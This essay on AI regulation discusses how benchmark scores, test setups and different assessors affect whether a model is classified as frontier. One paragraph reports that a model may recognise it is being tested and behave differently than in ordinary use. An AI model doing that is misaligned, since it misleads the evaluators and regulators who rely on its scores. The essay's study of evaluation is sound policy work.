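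A developer that has to classify a model before training it can only forecast its score. Suppose the developer forecasts an eight-point lead, with a standard error of five points, and the model needs a ten-point lead to qualify as frontier. The model then has about a one-in-three chance of qualifying. That chance probably justifies early practices that take little effort, such as publishing a test plan, but not delaying a release by months.

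Tests of the finished model can be more conclusive, and they should determine which duties apply at launch. The regulator still has to fix a date for the reference set, because a rival might release a better model during the tests. If that date is the day final testing begins, the developer knows which models its own will be compared with and can't escape the strictest practices by waiting for a rival to launch.

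Some abilities become apparent only after release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In July, the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used the model to find a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The work on HAWK took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, far more than evaluators could spend on one problem in a routine test.

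Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act allows for such late discoveries. It calls for benchmarks to supplement training compute as a guide to capability, and the European Commission can still designate a model later. Estimating capability early and correcting the estimate later is sensible, as long as somebody keeps evaluating the model after launch.

A new model can appear to set a record only because people worked harder with it. If nobody spent $100,000 using an earlier model on HAWK, that model might have been able to find the attack too. To credit Mythos with the advance, researchers would have to give the earlier model the same time, money and human help.

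Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A frontier classification could work the same way. A verdict that a model is not frontier might lapse after a major update, or when the provider learns of a method that greatly improves the model's results.

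### How the test setup changes the record

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test on which leading models scored under 1% when it appeared in March 2026, although people could solve all of its environments. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize verified both results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

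Astra is therefore either 21 points ahead of Fable 5.2 or almost nine behind. The 21-point lead isn't a fair comparison, because Fable might also do better with a setup designed for it. If such a setup raised Fable's score to 95%, Astra would lead by only five points.

The standard setup is better for ranking models because each one works under the same conditions, though those conditions may suit one company's models more than another's. Results from the adapted setup are closer to what a model can do for a user who prepares carefully, which matters more for judging danger. A regulator could ask for both results, and could give the developers of the record-holder and the challenger the same time and budget to prepare their adapted setups.

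Smaller differences in procedure also affect scores. CAISI tends to get lower results on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators do, probably because it uses different instructions, scaffolding and token limits. A new model tested elsewhere could therefore beat a record set at CAISI without being better than the model that set it. CAISI controlled these conditions across the models it compared. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-diamond result to check that it was running the model properly. A regulator should make the same check whenever its result is much lower than the developer's.

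### Recognised tests and convenient scores

A model may recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this than before. The effect could raise or lower a score, and evaluators can't always tell which. When they see such signs, they should be more cautious about a narrow result and give more weight to evidence from real use, such as incident reports.

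Developers may want different scores for different audiences. A record score helps them attract customers and investors, while a score just below a legal threshold saves them work and delay. In September 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Axios wrote that both had to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks.

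A company can advertise a record score and report an ordinary one for its classification without falsifying either, by using different test setups. A useful addition to the safeguards that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU would be to count every score that a company publishes, or shows to investors, as evidence in its classification. A company whose advertised and reported scores differed in this way would then have to explain why.

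### Who should do the measuring

Choosing an assessor involves a trade-off between access and independence, because the people who can see the most usually work for the developer or depend on its permission, while the most independent testers often see only the models on sale.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | All its own models, including those in training | None | Publishes what it chooses or what the law requires |
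| Public testers, such as Epoch AI | Mostly released models | Usually high | Usually publish scores and methods |
| Outside evaluators embedded in the company | Internal models, data and staff, within agreed limits | Partial, since the company grants the access | Publish their own reports, with redactions |
| Government | Depends on the law or on agreements with companies | Independent of the developer, but not of politics | Ranges from detailed results to secrecy |

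California relies mainly on the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how companies under SB 53 design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. This could work for a comparison with released models, because the developer can test its own model and outsiders can look up the record. But the developer would also choose the test setup and decide how to handle uncertainty, and either choice can change the result when the models are close. The government bodies therefore need to rerun some of the tests as well as read the company's account of them.

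Embedded evaluators became more common in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

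Unlike public testers, these evaluators can test a model before the public knows it exists. METR also works inside both companies. If its agreements let it use what it learns at one company when assessing the other, it could be unusually well placed to judge whether one company's unreleased model has overtaken the other's.

Redactions can remove the evidence that matters most, as they did in METR's November study of Anthropic's research pace. Delays are also a problem, because a report that finds a model is frontier a month after launch comes too late for the staged release that finding would have required. The evaluator could avoid this problem and still let the company protect its secrets by giving the regulator the full report before release and publishing a redacted version later.

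The other weakness is that evaluators need the company's permission, and a company that dislikes their conclusions may not renew the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, which for a frontier category would include choosing the benchmarks and the record-holder for comparison.

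Government testers can be very open about their methods and results. CAISI published DeepSeek's score on each benchmark, along with the settings, the token limits and the method of combining the results. It didn't need DeepSeek's help, because it could download the model and run it on rented chips. To test an unreleased closed model, it would need the developer's agreement or a legal power to demand access.

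Governments disclose less about their other tests. In July 2026, the UK and US institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The institutes did not name those models, so another developer can't compare its own model with the record-holder. Even less is public about the threshold under Executive Order 14409, because the level itself is classified.

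A government could in principle solve the problem of hidden records by collecting confidential scores from every leading company. A developer would submit its new model and learn only whether it had beaten the best one on the list. But even a yes or no would reveal something about rivals. If a company knew that the record lay within a 32-point range, it could submit five versions of a model with carefully chosen scores and narrow the record down to a single point. The government would therefore have to limit the number of submissions and accept only models that a company intended to use or release.

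Confidential scores would also make appeals difficult, because a provider can't dispute a comparison with a model it isn't allowed to see. The government could use these scores to decide which models to inspect first, but base the legal classification on public records that the provider can check.
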